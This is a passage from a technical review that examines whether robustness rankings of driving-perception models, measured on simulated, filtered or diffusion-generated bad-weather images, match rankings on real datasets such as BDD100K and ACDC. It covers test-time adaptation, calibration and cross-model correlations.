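| No adaptation | 55.5 | 44.2 | 46.7 |
| TENT | 55.3 | 43.1 | 49.7 |
| CoTTA | 57.4 | 44.4 | 48.6 |
| CoTICA | 57.6 | 45.2 | 48.9 |

The two set-ups don't match. Their unadapted models differ by 18 points in the day-to-night sequences and by 32 in the rain sequences. The CoTICA experiment uses DeepLabV3 with a ResNet-50 backbone and scores 14 classes. OoPk's higher numbers therefore don't show that it is the better method, and only results within the same table can be compared.

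Even those differences are hard to interpret, because Li and colleagues trained their starting model on SHIFT's discrete sequences, as in the CoTICA study, so it may already have learned from images of rain, fog and night. Its baseline of 79.1 in the rain sequences suggests that it had, compared with 54.6 in rain for DRN-D, which was trained only on clear days.

The gains are also small, at most 3 points. One reason may be that the tables give a single score for each type of change. If that score covers every frame, only about 3% of the frames in the "day to night" column have the sun low enough to count as night, so a 20-point gain in night accuracy would raise the column by roughly 0.6 points. Forgetting as daylight returns could also cancel out an improvement in the dark. The 2023 competition on SHIFT avoided part of this problem by scoring the frames around the midpoint separately.

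TENT's results in the second table are another reason for caution. It has the best mIoU in rain, 3 points above the unadapted model, but its accuracy on a second measure fell from 60.1% to 58.6%. If that measure is the average share of each class's pixels that the model labels correctly, TENT made the model miss more pixels but reduced its false positives by even more. That might be a bad trade for a small class such as pedestrians.

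None of these scores account for the time adaptation takes. CoTICA's teacher can label up to 14 altered versions of a frame. At SHIFT's ten frames per second, that would mean up to 140 extra predictions every second, in addition to training the student.

### Do the gains carry over to ACDC?

Both studies also tested their methods on real images, using a SegFormer-B5 trained on Cityscapes and cycling three times through ACDC's fog, night, rain and snow images, one condition at a time. The table shows the average difference in mIoU from the unadapted model. The SHIFT columns are plain averages over the three types of change.

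| Method | SHIFT, OoPk experiment | SHIFT, CoTICA experiment | ACDC, first round | ACDC, all three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | +0.7 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| CoTTA | +0.9 | +1.3 | +1.8 | +1.9 |
| OoPk (larger version) | +1.5 | not tested | +4.8 | +5.1 |
| CoTICA | not tested | +1.8 | +5.7 | +6.2 |

In every comparison, the new method ranks first, CoTTA second and TENT last. This consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers who ran each comparison also developed the new method and had an incentive to tune it until it came first on both datasets. Only the comparison between TENT and CoTTA is independent, and their ACDC scores are identical to the decimal in the two studies, so those scores presumably come from a single experiment.

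The ranking of TENT and CoTTA also differs between SHIFT and ACDC when each condition is considered separately. On ACDC, CoTTA scored higher in fog, at night and in rain. On SHIFT, CoTTA scored higher in fog in both experiments, but TENT scored higher in rain in both. In the day-to-night sequences, TENT led in one experiment and CoTTA in the other. The SHIFT results matched the ACDC ranking in three of six comparisons, the rate expected by chance.

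The effect of adaptation can also change sign, since TENT helped on SHIFT and hurt on ACDC. Simulation may explain part of this difference, but the length of the test also matters. In the first ACDC round, TENT stayed close to the unadapted model's average of 56.7, but it fell to 55.9 in the second and 55.0 in the third as its errors built up.

The choice of network may matter even more. Maharana and colleagues list TENT as requiring batch normalisation, a layer type common in convolutional networks but with only a small part in SegFormer. On the same artificially altered Cityscapes images, TENT raised DeepLabV3+'s score by 17 points in the first round and lowered SegFormer-B5's by 0.4. In the CoTICA study, the SHIFT test used a convolutional network and the ACDC test used a transformer, so TENT might have helped on ACDC with a different network.

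The ACDC test jumps from fog to night, while conditions in the SHIFT test change gradually and then return to the start. Li and colleagues checked whether the order of the ACDC conditions matters for OoPk and found almost no effect, with averages between 61.0 and 61.3. But all four orders they tried are the same cycle with a different starting point. Night always comes after fog, except when it comes first, so the result gives little evidence of what would happen if night came after snow.

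A fairer comparison would use one network, trained only on clear daytime images, and the same pattern of change on both datasets, so that neither the type of network nor the speed of the change could explain a difference in results. Researchers could drop SHIFT's gradual transitions, show its fog, night and rain images in ACDC's order, and check whether the same methods improve or worsen results on both datasets.

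## Do rankings found in a simulator hold on real roads?

A simulator helps engineers choose between models only if the model that does best in simulated fog also does best in real fog. Sun and colleagues claim that this holds for SHIFT. They call its ranking of methods and its pattern of degradation "compatible" with those of BDD100K, but they don't define "compatible" or give a correlation. They chose BDD100K because it covers more of SHIFT's tasks than any other real dataset with labels for weather and time of day. Their main evidence is a chart of six models. They also published two tables of SHIFT and BDD100K results, whose numbers agree only in part.

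### What the comparison tested

The chart covers three detectors (YOLO v3, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN) and three segmentation models (FCN, DRN-D and DeepLab v3+). All six were trained only on clear-weather images. The chart compares their accuracy in each SHIFT condition with their accuracy in the matching BDD100K condition.

Sun and colleagues describe the models as trained on SHIFT and BDD100K. The scores suggest that they trained a separate network on each dataset, rather than one network on both. In a table comparing datasets, DRN-D scores 83.6 mIoU on SHIFT's daytime images, exactly the score of the network trained on SHIFT alone. Its score of 47.9 on BDD100K's daytime images is close to the 46.0 that a network trained only on BDD100K reached in another experiment.

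Training models separately on simulated and real images tests whether a simulator can help engineers choose a design. For example, if Cascade R-CNN beats YOLO v3 in SHIFT's fog after both have trained on SHIFT, an engineer might expect it to win in real fog after both have trained on real images. Testing whether CARLA can predict how much accuracy an already trained network will lose in real fog requires running that network, with the same parameters, on both simulated and real images.

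The SHIFT and BDD100K networks also can't have learned from equal amounts of data. Sun and colleagues give 20,000 images as the training set for segmentation, but BDD100K has pixel labels for only 10,000 images, and many of those don't show clear daytime. The BDD100K networks must therefore have learned from less than half as many images. A small training set can make a network fragile, as the multitask experiment on SHIFT suggested. Similar drops on SHIFT and BDD100K could therefore come from harsher weather in the simulator and a smaller training set on the real side.

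### Three models are too few

Full agreement between the simulator and real-road rankings would be less convincing than the odds against chance suggest, because nobody expects these models to be equally good. Two random rankings of three models match one time in six, so the rankings would match by chance for both the detectors and the segmentation models one time in 36.

Cascade R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN by refining each box in several steps. FCN dates from 2015 and DeepLab v3+ from 2018. Someone who knew only the models' clear-weather results could probably guess most of their order in fog, whether in a simulator or on a real road. Checking the order in six conditions adds little if the same model leads in all of them for the same reason.

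A gap in general accuracy can hide a change in the robustness ranking between simulator and road. In an invented example, model A scores 60 mAP in clear weather and model B scores 50. In simulated fog, A loses 25% and B loses 30%, so they score 45 and 35. In real fog, A loses 40% and B again loses 30%, so they score 36 and 35. A ranks first in accuracy both times, but the robustness ranking reverses because A loses a larger share of its accuracy than B in real fog.

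The six models are also closely related. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN both use ResNet-50 to extract image features, and Sun and colleagues list it for all three segmentation models. Models that share a feature extractor may lose similar shares of their accuracy, in which case a robustness ranking would depend on small differences.

A lead of one or two points in a single run isn't enough to rank two models. DRN-D has two scores on BDD100K, 47.9 and 46.0, from what looks like nearly the same experiment. The gap may reflect random variation in training or a slightly different choice of daytime images.

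### Rain and night in three datasets

Sun and colleagues trained DRN-D separately on the daytime images of VIPER (the dataset made from a video game), SHIFT and BDD100K, then tested each network on the other conditions in its own dataset. The largest relative drop was 10.6% on VIPER, 48.8% on SHIFT and 57.0% on BDD100K. They conclude that SHIFT is closer to real-world trends than VIPER.

The largest drop doesn't always come from the same condition. On VIPER it comes from rain, and on the other two datasets from night. Their mIoU scores give a separate drop for each:

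| Dataset | Daytime mIoU | Rain mIoU | Drop in rain | Night mIoU | Drop at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | 59.3 | 53.0 | 10.6% | 55.1 | 7.1% |
| SHIFT | 83.6 | 54.6 | 34.7% | 42.8 | 48.8% |
| BDD100K | 47.9 | 37.6 | 21.5% | 20.6 | 57.0% |

At night, SHIFT differs from BDD100K by 8 percentage points, while VIPER differs by 50. In rain, VIPER is slightly closer, with a drop 11 points smaller than BDD100K's, while SHIFT's is 13 points larger. Night is worse than rain on both SHIFT and BDD100K, but rain is worse on VIPER, so only SHIFT matches the real order.

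The real night score is also uncertain, because BDD100K has only a few hundred pixel-labelled night images and Sakaridis and colleagues consider their labels unreliable. If some of the labels are wrong, a network loses points for correct predictions, and the true drop at night may be smaller than 57%. The 48.8% drop in SHIFT might then be closer to the true drop than it appears, or larger than it.

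Averaged over all conditions outside the source domain, Faster R-CNN lost 28% and DRN-D lost 24% on SHIFT. On BDD100K, they lost 17% and 19%. The BDD100K averages may weight the conditions differently, but they suggest that SHIFT's mix of bad weather and darkness is harder than BDD100K's. A loss measured on SHIFT shouldn't be used to predict the loss on real roads, even if the order of the models turns out to be right.

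### Calibration: the averages agree, the conditions don't

Sun and colleagues also compared three ways of getting confidence values from a segmentation model. "Softmax" takes them directly from a single network. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times, each time with random parts switched off, and averages the results. A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. The table gives the expected calibration error in percent, where lower is better. The last column counts how many of the three pairs of methods rank in the same order on both datasets.

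| Condition | SHIFT softmax | SHIFT dropout | SHIFT ensemble | BDD100K softmax | BDD100K dropout | BDD100K ensemble | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daytime (source) | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 9.6 | 12.3 | 12.6 | 1 |
| Partly cloudy | 32.6 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 23.2 | 22.0 | 18.8 | 3 |
| Overcast | 14.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 | 9.9 | 7.8 | 9.2 | 2 |
| Fog | 48.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 9.7 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 0 |
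| Rain | 64.3 | 10.0 | 8.9 | 7.7 | 11.4 | 11.8 | 0 |
| Dawn or dusk | 43.7 | 27.2 | 18.7 | 10.6 | 13.1 | 13.9 | 0 |
| Night | 64.7 | 39.6 | 36.9 | 48.6 | 41.4 | 39.8 | 3 |
| Published average outside the source | 45.2 | 19.7 | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 3 |

Sun and colleagues claim that the ranking carries over to real data, and the averages support this. On both datasets, the ensemble is best, dropout is second and softmax is last. But the gap between first and last is 27.2 points on SHIFT and only 0.9 on BDD100K.

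SHIFT and BDD100K often rank the methods differently within the same condition. Softmax is worst in all seven conditions on SHIFT but best in four of the seven on BDD100K. In fog, in rain and at dawn or dusk, the two datasets rank the methods in exactly opposite order. Over all seven conditions, the datasets agree on 9 of 21 pairwise comparisons between methods, slightly fewer than the 10.5 expected by chance.

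The agreement between the SHIFT and BDD100K averages depends on the night condition. Without night, the BDD100K averages are 12.2 for softmax, 13.1 for the ensemble and 13.5 for dropout, so softmax moves from last place to first. The order on SHIFT stays the same when night is left out.

An engineer relying on SHIFT's rain results would have a strong reason to choose an ensemble, which cuts the error from 64.3 to 8.9 but requires running several networks on every frame. On BDD100K, however, the ensemble's error in rain is higher than a single network's.

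Sun and colleagues write that calibration gets worse away from the source domain on both datasets. This is true for every method in every condition on SHIFT, but on BDD100K, 6 of the 18 calibration values are better than in clear daytime, including all three for rain.

Some findings from the simulator also hold on real roads. For every method on both datasets, night is the worst condition, and calibration is worse under partly cloudy skies than under overcast ones. The ensemble is the best method at night on both. Few people would have guessed the result for cloudy skies, since an overcast sky is further from clear weather, so this match is better evidence for the simulator than agreement that night is hard. However, it only concerns which conditions are harder, and an engineer choosing a model needs to know how the models rank.

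### BDD100K has very little fog

Sakaridis and colleagues counted only 23 foggy images among the dataset's images with pixel labels. Unless the dataset's own weather tags mark many more, the real-world fog scores for segmentation and its calibration come from about 23 street scenes. Each image contains hundreds of thousands of labelled pixels, but those pixels share the same fog, street and camera exposure, so a difference of two or three points in calibration error could easily come from the choice of scenes.

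Many more BDD100K images have bounding boxes for detection, but fog is scarce among them too. Song and colleagues grouped about 10,000 images from the validation set by weather and time of day, and dropped every group with fewer than 50 images. They report a result for fog in daytime but not for fog at dusk or at night. If they applied their rule consistently, the validation set has at least 50 foggy images from daytime, fewer than 50 from dusk, and fewer than 50 from night.

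The claim about rankings is therefore weakest in the condition where, apart from night, the performance of SHIFT's detectors differs most from clear weather. The comparison can't cover snow at all, because BDD100K has images of it but SHIFT has none.

### Virtual KITTI: copies of real drives

SHIFT and BDD100K show different streets, so any disagreement between them could come from the scenes instead of the rendering. Virtual KITTI, which Gaidon and colleagues released in 2016, avoids this problem. They used a game engine to rebuild the streets and traffic in videos from KITTI, a widely used set of real drives. This let them render a close copy of each drive and versions of it in other weather.

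Gaidon and colleagues checked their virtual copies of real videos by running multi-object trackers, which follow each vehicle from frame to frame, on both the copies and the originals. According to a survey by Song and colleagues, the trackers' performance differed only slightly between the two, and Gaidon and colleagues took this as evidence that conclusions from the virtual videos hold for real ones.

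This comparison is better controlled than SHIFT's, but it checks only the original conditions. A foggy version of a KITTI drive has no real counterpart, because nobody recorded the same traffic on the same street in fog. Suppose a tracker scores 80 on a real video, 78 on its virtual copy and 60 on the foggy copy (these numbers are invented). The 2-point gap shows that the rendered street is realistic enough for this tracker, but not whether real fog would also lower the score by 18 points. To validate the weather, researchers would need a second real drive in fog and a virtual copy of that drive.

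The dataset also leaves out much of what makes driving at night or in fog dangerous. Song and colleagues report that it has no night scenes and includes vehicles but no pedestrians or cyclists.

Song and colleagues name only Virtual KITTI and SHIFT as examples of datasets whose creators tested whether conclusions transfer to real images. Their own quality score gives SHIFT 4.84 out of 5 and Virtual KITTI 4.73. It combines eleven criteria, such as coverage and balance, but none measures whether models rank in the same order on a dataset as on real images. The closest is adaptability, which reflects how much performance a model trained on the dataset loses on other datasets.

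### From Virtual KITTI to real weather

In their own experiment, Song and colleagues also trained a small car detector, YOLOv5s, on three Virtual KITTI videos. They tested it on a fourth Virtual KITTI video, 3,769 real KITTI images and the groups of BDD100K images, then divided each mAP by the mAP on the virtual test video.

The detector kept 49% of its accuracy on BDD100K's clear daytime images and 25% on its clear night images. It therefore lost about half its accuracy between the simulator and real daylight, and about half of the remainder between real day and real night. If simulator-trained models are ranked on real images, the top model could simply be the one least affected by the change from rendered to real images, whatever the weather.

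To separate the effect of the weather, one can take the real clear-daytime score as the starting point. The table compares the resulting drops with those of Faster R-CNN on SHIFT:

| Condition | Faster R-CNN, trained and tested on SHIFT | YOLOv5s, trained on Virtual KITTI and tested on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Overcast | 12% | 4% |
| Rain | 12% | 18% |
| Dawn or dusk | 20% | 11% |
| Fog | 55% | 20% |
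| Night | 67% | 49% |

Night is worst and fog second worst in both columns. Eight of the ten pairs of conditions have the same order in both. The two exceptions involve rain, which lowers accuracy more than dusk or overcast skies on BDD100K but not on SHIFT. The detectors and training data differ between the columns, so the table can only show a rough similarity.

Simulated and real losses are less similar in size, especially in fog. Losses also vary among real fog images. Mahin and colleagues found almost no loss in ACDC's fog for detectors trained on BDD100K. A simulated fog loss of 55% might be right for some real fog but far too high for the fog in these two datasets.

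SHIFT's main experiment changes the weather only by day and the daylight only under clear skies, so it can't show how the two combine. The BDD100K groups also include rain and snow at night. At night, the detector kept 25% of its original accuracy under clear skies, 24% in rain and 25% in snow, so bad weather made almost no further difference. By day, rain lowered the share from 49% to 40%. Song and colleagues attribute the poor results at night to the lack of night scenes in Virtual KITTI.

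### Studies from 2025 and 2026

A convincing test would run at least five models in simulated and real versions of the same conditions. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this for a driving simulator and published both rankings, though several come close to doing one part of the test.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* tests five detectors trained on COCO, a collection of real photographs. It runs the same trained networks on images of a stop sign, first in the CARLA simulator and then in recordings from a test car. The researchers matched the simulated camera set-up to the real one. This design could show whether CARLA predicts how a trained network will behave on a road.

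However, the study doesn't compare how the detectors rank in simulation and on real roads. It averages the confidence of all five and uses YOLOv8 to illustrate the effect of individual weather settings, because the other detectors showed similar trends. The researchers describe the real drives as a limited set and the validation as qualitative. Accuracy fell in the real tests, as they expected from the simulation, but most simulators would pass that test. If they published each detector's confidence for matching simulated and real runs, the same data could be used to test whether the rankings hold, at least for one stop sign.

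*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) checks simulated images against real ones for detecting lane markings. For each of three real datasets, the researchers trained one network on the real images, one on simulated images, and one on simulated images followed by 100 real ones. They call the gap between simulated and real data acceptable, and found that the 100 real images narrowed it. They also had people rate how natural the images looked, and 150 simulated images averaged 3.89, compared with 3.98 for 150 real ones.

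Neither check ranks the networks, since they all have the same design. How natural an image looks to people is also a doubtful stand-in, as Panwar and colleagues showed in their dehazing tests.

*S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a camera detector trained on clean images scored 7.9 for cars in real fog and at least 22.7 in simulated fog. The simulated fog was added to real photographs rather than generated in a driving simulator. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested only one camera-only detector, so their results can't show whether several such detectors would rank the same in simulated and real fog.

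The results for TENT and CoTTA on SHIFT and ACDC are probably the closest recent comparison of rankings, but they cover methods for updating a model rather than models with fixed parameters.

Real-world rankings of frozen models are scarce too. Mahin and colleagues write that few studies have compared modern detectors across kinds of weather after training only on clear images. Their results on ACDC could be used to check a simulator's ranking. Someone could train the same five detectors on SHIFT's clear daytime images with the same settings, test them in SHIFT's fog, rain and night, and compare the order with the one on ACDC. The ACDC average would have to exclude snow, since the SHIFT test wouldn't include it. Each detector would need several training runs, and DETR would need settings that suit it.

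A second experiment could take the five networks already trained on BDD100K and run them on SHIFT without changes. Comparing both experiments with the real-road results would show whether a simulator is better at ranking designs or at ranking finished networks. Both comparisons should cover relative drops as well as accuracy.

### Better training is not evidence of a better ranking

Sun and colleagues also show that SHIFT images are useful for training. They combined real clear-daytime images from BDD100K with SHIFT images from all conditions, then tested DRN-D on BDD100K:

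| Training images | mIoU in clear daytime | mIoU in other conditions | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K only | 46.04 | 37.37 | 18.8% |
| With 6,000 SHIFT images | 47.11 | 38.56 | 18.1% |
| With 12,000 SHIFT images | 51.20 | 39.76 | 22.3% |
| With 24,000 SHIFT images | 51.09 | 39.23 | 23.2% |

With 12,000 SHIFT images, accuracy rose by 5.2 points in clear daytime and by 2.4 points in the other conditions. This experiment included only one segmentation model, so it doesn't show whether SHIFT is realistic enough to rank models.

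The scores don't show that the simulated weather itself was useful either. The network gained more than twice as much in clear daytime, where it already had real training images, as in the conditions it had seen only in SHIFT, and its relative drop from clear daytime to those conditions increased. It may mainly have learned the shapes of cars, roads and buildings from the additional images, which it could have learned from simulated clear days as well.

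Training and testing also place different demands on synthetic images. Song and colleagues describe domain randomisation, in which researchers vary a simulated scene at random so that a network learns the essential features of an object. These images can be good for training even if they don't look like any real street. Test images have to affect each model the way real weather does, because a simulation error that hurts one model more than another can change the ranking.

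The benefit was smaller for detection. Faster R-CNN's AP outside the source domain rose from 26.5 without SHIFT images to 27.4 with 5,000 of them, then fell to 25.4 with 10,000. Improvement from training on a dataset is therefore not a measure of its realism, since it can depend on how many of the images are used.

One more training run that adds 12,000 SHIFT images of clear days only would show whether the simulated rain and darkness contribute anything. If accuracy in real rain and at night rose by the same 2.4 points, the simulated conditions would have had no measurable effect.

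## Do rankings found on edited or generated images hold on real roads?

Researchers can also create images of bad weather without a driving simulator, by editing photographs of clear days or generating new images with a neural network. Much of this work starts from Cityscapes, because dozens of segmentation models trained on it are public, and researchers can compare how those models rank on synthetic images with how they rank on ACDC's images of real weather. One of the studies below covers 40 segmentation models, while the comparison of SHIFT with BDD100K covered three.

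### Filters for whole images

The simplest method uses "common corruptions", 15 image filters that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019 to test image classifiers. Michaelis and colleagues adapted them to images of any size, including street scenes. Some filters add noise or blur, and others imitate digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression. Four relate to weather and light (snow, frost, fog and brightness), but none covers rain or night.

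Each filter has five preset severity levels. According to *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), programmers apply the same values to every image and prioritise control over physical realism. The fog filter adds haze without accounting for how far away objects are, so a car ten metres away can fade as much as one at a hundred metres. A fog severity of 3 therefore can't be converted to metres of visibility.

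### Fog and rain added to photographs

A more physical method needs the distance ℓ(x) between the camera and whatever appears at each pixel x. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) uses the standard formula:

I(x) = R(x) × t(x) + L × (1 − t(x))

t(x) = e^(−βℓ(x))

R is the pixel's brightness in clear air, I is its brightness in fog, and L is the brightness of the fog. The transmission t and the attenuation coefficient β mean the same as in Panwar and colleagues' fog. Suppose a dark car with a brightness of 40 stands in front of a white wall with a brightness of 220, both 100 metres away, in fog with a brightness of 200. At a β of 0.02 per metre, t is 0.135. The car's brightness becomes 178 and the wall's 203, so the contrast between them falls from 180 to about 24.

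Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, who later made ACDC, applied this method to Cityscapes in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017). Their dataset, Foggy Cityscapes, keeps the original labels and has five versions, each with a constant β. Three of them are in common use. The visibilities below follow from the 5% contrast rule, V ≈ 3 / β:

| β per metre | Visibility | Light left from an object at 50 m | Light left from an object at 100 m |
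|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 78% | 61% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 61% | 37% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 37% | 14% |

The densest of these fogs is only slightly denser than the lightest one in Panwar and colleagues' CARLA dataset, where visibility is 165 metres.

The added fog is only as accurate as the distances used to compute it. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) points out that depth data usually gives the distance to the image plane instead of the distance to the camera. An object 25 degrees off to the side is 10% further away than its depth value, so it gets too little fog. Depth errors at the edge between a near object and a distant background also leave visible artefacts in Foggy Cityscapes.

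Rain takes more steps. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, first dim distant objects, because most raindrops are too far away to show up individually and act like fog. For a rainfall rate R in millimetres per hour, the share of light that gets through is

e^(−0.312 × R^0.67 × d)

where d has to be in kilometres for the values to make sense. At 100 mm per hour, this veil alone corresponds to a visibility of about 440 metres, and at 200 mm to about 280 metres. Next, a physical simulation computes the path of every drop larger than 1 mm. For each of these drops, the software picks a matching streak from a library of recorded ones, adjusts its brightness to the surroundings and blends it into the photograph. Finally, it restores the picture's average brightness, as a camera's automatic exposure would.

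This rain leaves the road dry and the sky unchanged. To add wetness, Tremblay and colleagues trained a second network on unpaired clear and rainy photographs, and it produces wet roads and grey skies. In their study, 67 people rated how realistic the rain looked. On a scale converted to run from 0 to 1, real photographs averaged 0.77, the network's images 0.68, the physical method 0.44 and a combination of the two 0.52. The network therefore made the most realistic synthetic images, but it gives no control over the amount of rain.

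### Images generated from label maps

A diffusion model creates an image by removing noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public diffusion model, and trained an add-on that makes it follow a segmentation label map. They trained the add-on only on Cityscapes images and their labels.

Each test image is generated from a label map in the Cityscapes validation set and a short caption of the original photograph, with "in fog", "in rain", "in snow" or "in night" added to the caption. The software produces a new street scene with the same layout under those conditions, in about four seconds on an ordinary graphics card. It needs no distance map or real bad-weather images.

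The label map now serves as the ground truth for an image that a network generated. *FlyAwareV2* (2025), which describes a dataset of drone images, warns that diffusion models often alter the structure of a scene. If the diffusion model draws a tree where the map shows a wall, a segmentation model that correctly recognises the tree is marked wrong. Loiseau and colleagues assume that the generated image keeps the layout of the label map, but acknowledge that this is debatable for snow, which can cover what the label describes.

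### Forty segmentation models

Loiseau and colleagues collected 40 public segmentation models trained only on Cityscapes, from the small MobileNetV3 to large transformers such as SegFormer-B5. They measured each model's mIoU on the generated images and on the matching part of ACDC, then computed the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. They also tried a larger generator, SDXL, and two older methods: an image-translation network trained on real bad-weather images, and the physics-based simulated fog of Foggy Cityscapes.

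| Source of test images | Night | Rain | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| SDXL | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Image-translation network | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | not tested |
| Physical fog | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.82 |

A correlation doesn't directly say how often the ranking is right. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, the share of model pairs in the same order is

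share = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where a coin toss would give 50%. A correlation of 0.85 means 82% of pairs, and 0.77 means 78%. The generated night images would therefore put the wrong model ahead in about one comparison in six, mostly between models with similar scores.

As a baseline, Loiseau and colleagues also correlated the models' scores on ordinary, clear Cityscapes images with their scores on ACDC. At night, this correlation was less than half as strong as the one for scores on the generated images. Daytime scores are therefore a poor guide to which model copes best with darkness, and a much worse one than scores on the generated images.

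In fog, the clear images reached 0.78 and images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached 0.77, so an engineer choosing a model for fog would have done just as well with the clear-weather scores as with the generated images. Only SDXL and the physical fog beat the clear images. If the 40 models were independent, a standard formula would put the 95% interval around 0.77 at roughly 0.60 to 0.87. The real uncertainty is larger because the models include eight versions of SegFormer and many pairs that differ only in size.

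About 500 generated images were enough for a stable correlation, which is useful for planning a test. More images can't make up for testing only a few models, which was the main weakness of the SHIFT comparison.

The agreement is also much weaker for single classes than for mIoU. Loiseau and colleagues list the correlation for each of the 19 classes in each of ACDC's four conditions. Only one of the 76 values, for trucks in fog, is higher than the mIoU correlation for the same condition. For pedestrians, the values range from 0.52 in rain to 0.72 at night. For sky in rain, the correlation is 0.07, so the generated images are almost useless for predicting which model will best recognise the sky in real rain. Sky also has the largest loss of any class in SHIFT's rain.

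Loiseau and colleagues also used generated images for calibration. They fit a correction that raises or lowers a model's confidence overall and tested it on ACDC. Calibration error fell for 90% of the models at night, 92.5% in fog, 95% in snow and all of them in rain. A varied set of images without rain also improved every model's calibration in real rain, so using a variety of unfamiliar images apparently matters more than matching the weather.

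### Filters compared with real weather

Agnihotri and colleagues ran the same kind of test with common corruptions. They list 26 combinations of architecture and feature extractor for Cityscapes, including UNet from 2015 and the much newer InternImage. They used only severity 3 because they considered severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. The last column converts each correlation using the formula above.

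| Filter | Real condition in ACDC | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

A model's lowest score across the 15 filters correlated slightly better with its ACDC score than its average did. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones when comparing models, though not for every condition.

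The weak result for night is unsurprising, since the brightness filter makes images lighter. The weak result for fog is more serious because the fog filter is meant to imitate fog. A filter that overlays a picture of frost on the image predicted the real fog ranking better than the fog filter did.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors, also reports a strong correlation between results on filtered images and results on ACDC. It refers to Agnihotri and colleagues' paper for the details, so this isn't independent confirmation.

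### How the average can agree when single conditions don't

Suppose a model's score in any condition is the sum of its general ability and a part specific to that condition. If general ability varies between models with a standard deviation of q, and the specific part with a standard deviation of e, two single conditions correlate at

r = q² / (q² + e²)

Averaging over m synthetic and n real conditions cancels much of the specific part:

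r = q² / √((q² + e²/m) × (q² + e²/n))

If any two single conditions correlated at 0.35, the average of 15 filters and the average of four real conditions would correlate at 0.78, close to the 0.759 that Agnihotri and colleagues measured. This calculation is too simple, since their single correlations vary widely, but it shows that the averages can correlate strongly even if no filter resembles its real counterpart.

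The averaged score mainly reflects a model's general ability, as does its score on clear images. Agnihotri and colleagues don't report how well clear-weather scores predict the ACDC results. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether testing every model with 15 filters improves the ranking.

An engineer who wants one model for all conditions could still use the average. But if the car has to drive through fog, the correlation for fog matters, and a high average doesn't make up for a low correlation in fog.

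### Why do the studies disagree about fog?

Both studies used models trained on Cityscapes and compared them on ACDC's fog, but the correlations range from 0.349 to 0.89. Some of the gap comes from how the fog was simulated. In an appendix, Loiseau and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 for physical fog, 0.78 for clear images and 0.70 for the common-corruption fog filter, so the filtered photographs gave a less accurate ranking than the unedited ones.

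For the same type of filter, the correlation is still 0.70 in one study and 0.349 in the other. Chance could explain part of this difference. Assuming independent models, the 95% interval is about 0.50 to 0.83 for the first study's 40 models and −0.04 to 0.65 for the second study's 26, so the two intervals overlap.

The correlation also depends on which models are tested. In the formula for single conditions, a specific part of 4 points gives a correlation of 0.80 if the models' general ability varies by 8 points, but only 0.36 if it varies by 3. A collection that mixes weak and strong models will therefore show a high correlation even when the test images are mediocre. Loiseau and colleagues include several small, fast networks that Agnihotri and colleagues leave out. This difference in models can't be the whole explanation unless the 26 combinations differ much less from one another in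 fog than in snow, where the correlation was strong.

The real fog in ACDC may also be so mild that differences between the models' scores reflect only their general ability. Loiseau and colleagues count it among the conditions closest to Cityscapes, and Mahin and colleagues found that it barely lowered detection scores. A test on dense real fog might give quite different correlations for the same synthetic images.

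Testing all 40 models on fog-filtered images at all five severities would settle much of this, if the clear-weather baseline came from the same models.

### Images that look right and images that rank well

The most realistic images do not necessarily give the most accurate ranking. Loiseau and colleagues compared sets of images using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is calculated from features that a neural network extracts and is lower for more similar sets. The FID between clear Cityscapes images and ACDC's fog images is 184.8. Stable Diffusion 1.5 lowers it to 163.3 and physical fog lowers it to 182.8, while the fog filter raises it to 191.1. This order only partly matches the correlations, because physical fog predicts the real ranking better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 does.

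The mismatch is clearer for snow. The snow filter increases the distance to real snow from 194.8 to 210.7, and Agnihotri and colleagues note that its output looks different from real snow to a human observer. Yet it gave the best correlation in their study. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) used a vision-language model to judge realism. Rule-based editing did best in fog, and only 3–19% of its snow and rain images passed. Agnihotri and colleagues found the reverse for ranking models, where their snow filter did well and their fog filter did badly.

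People's judgements have the same limit. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), participants preferred a new fog-rendering method to an older one in 93% of 440 comparisons. According to the study, there is no widely accepted measure of fog realism for driving images. Even with such a measure, researchers would have to check separately whether the images rank models correctly.

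### Detectors

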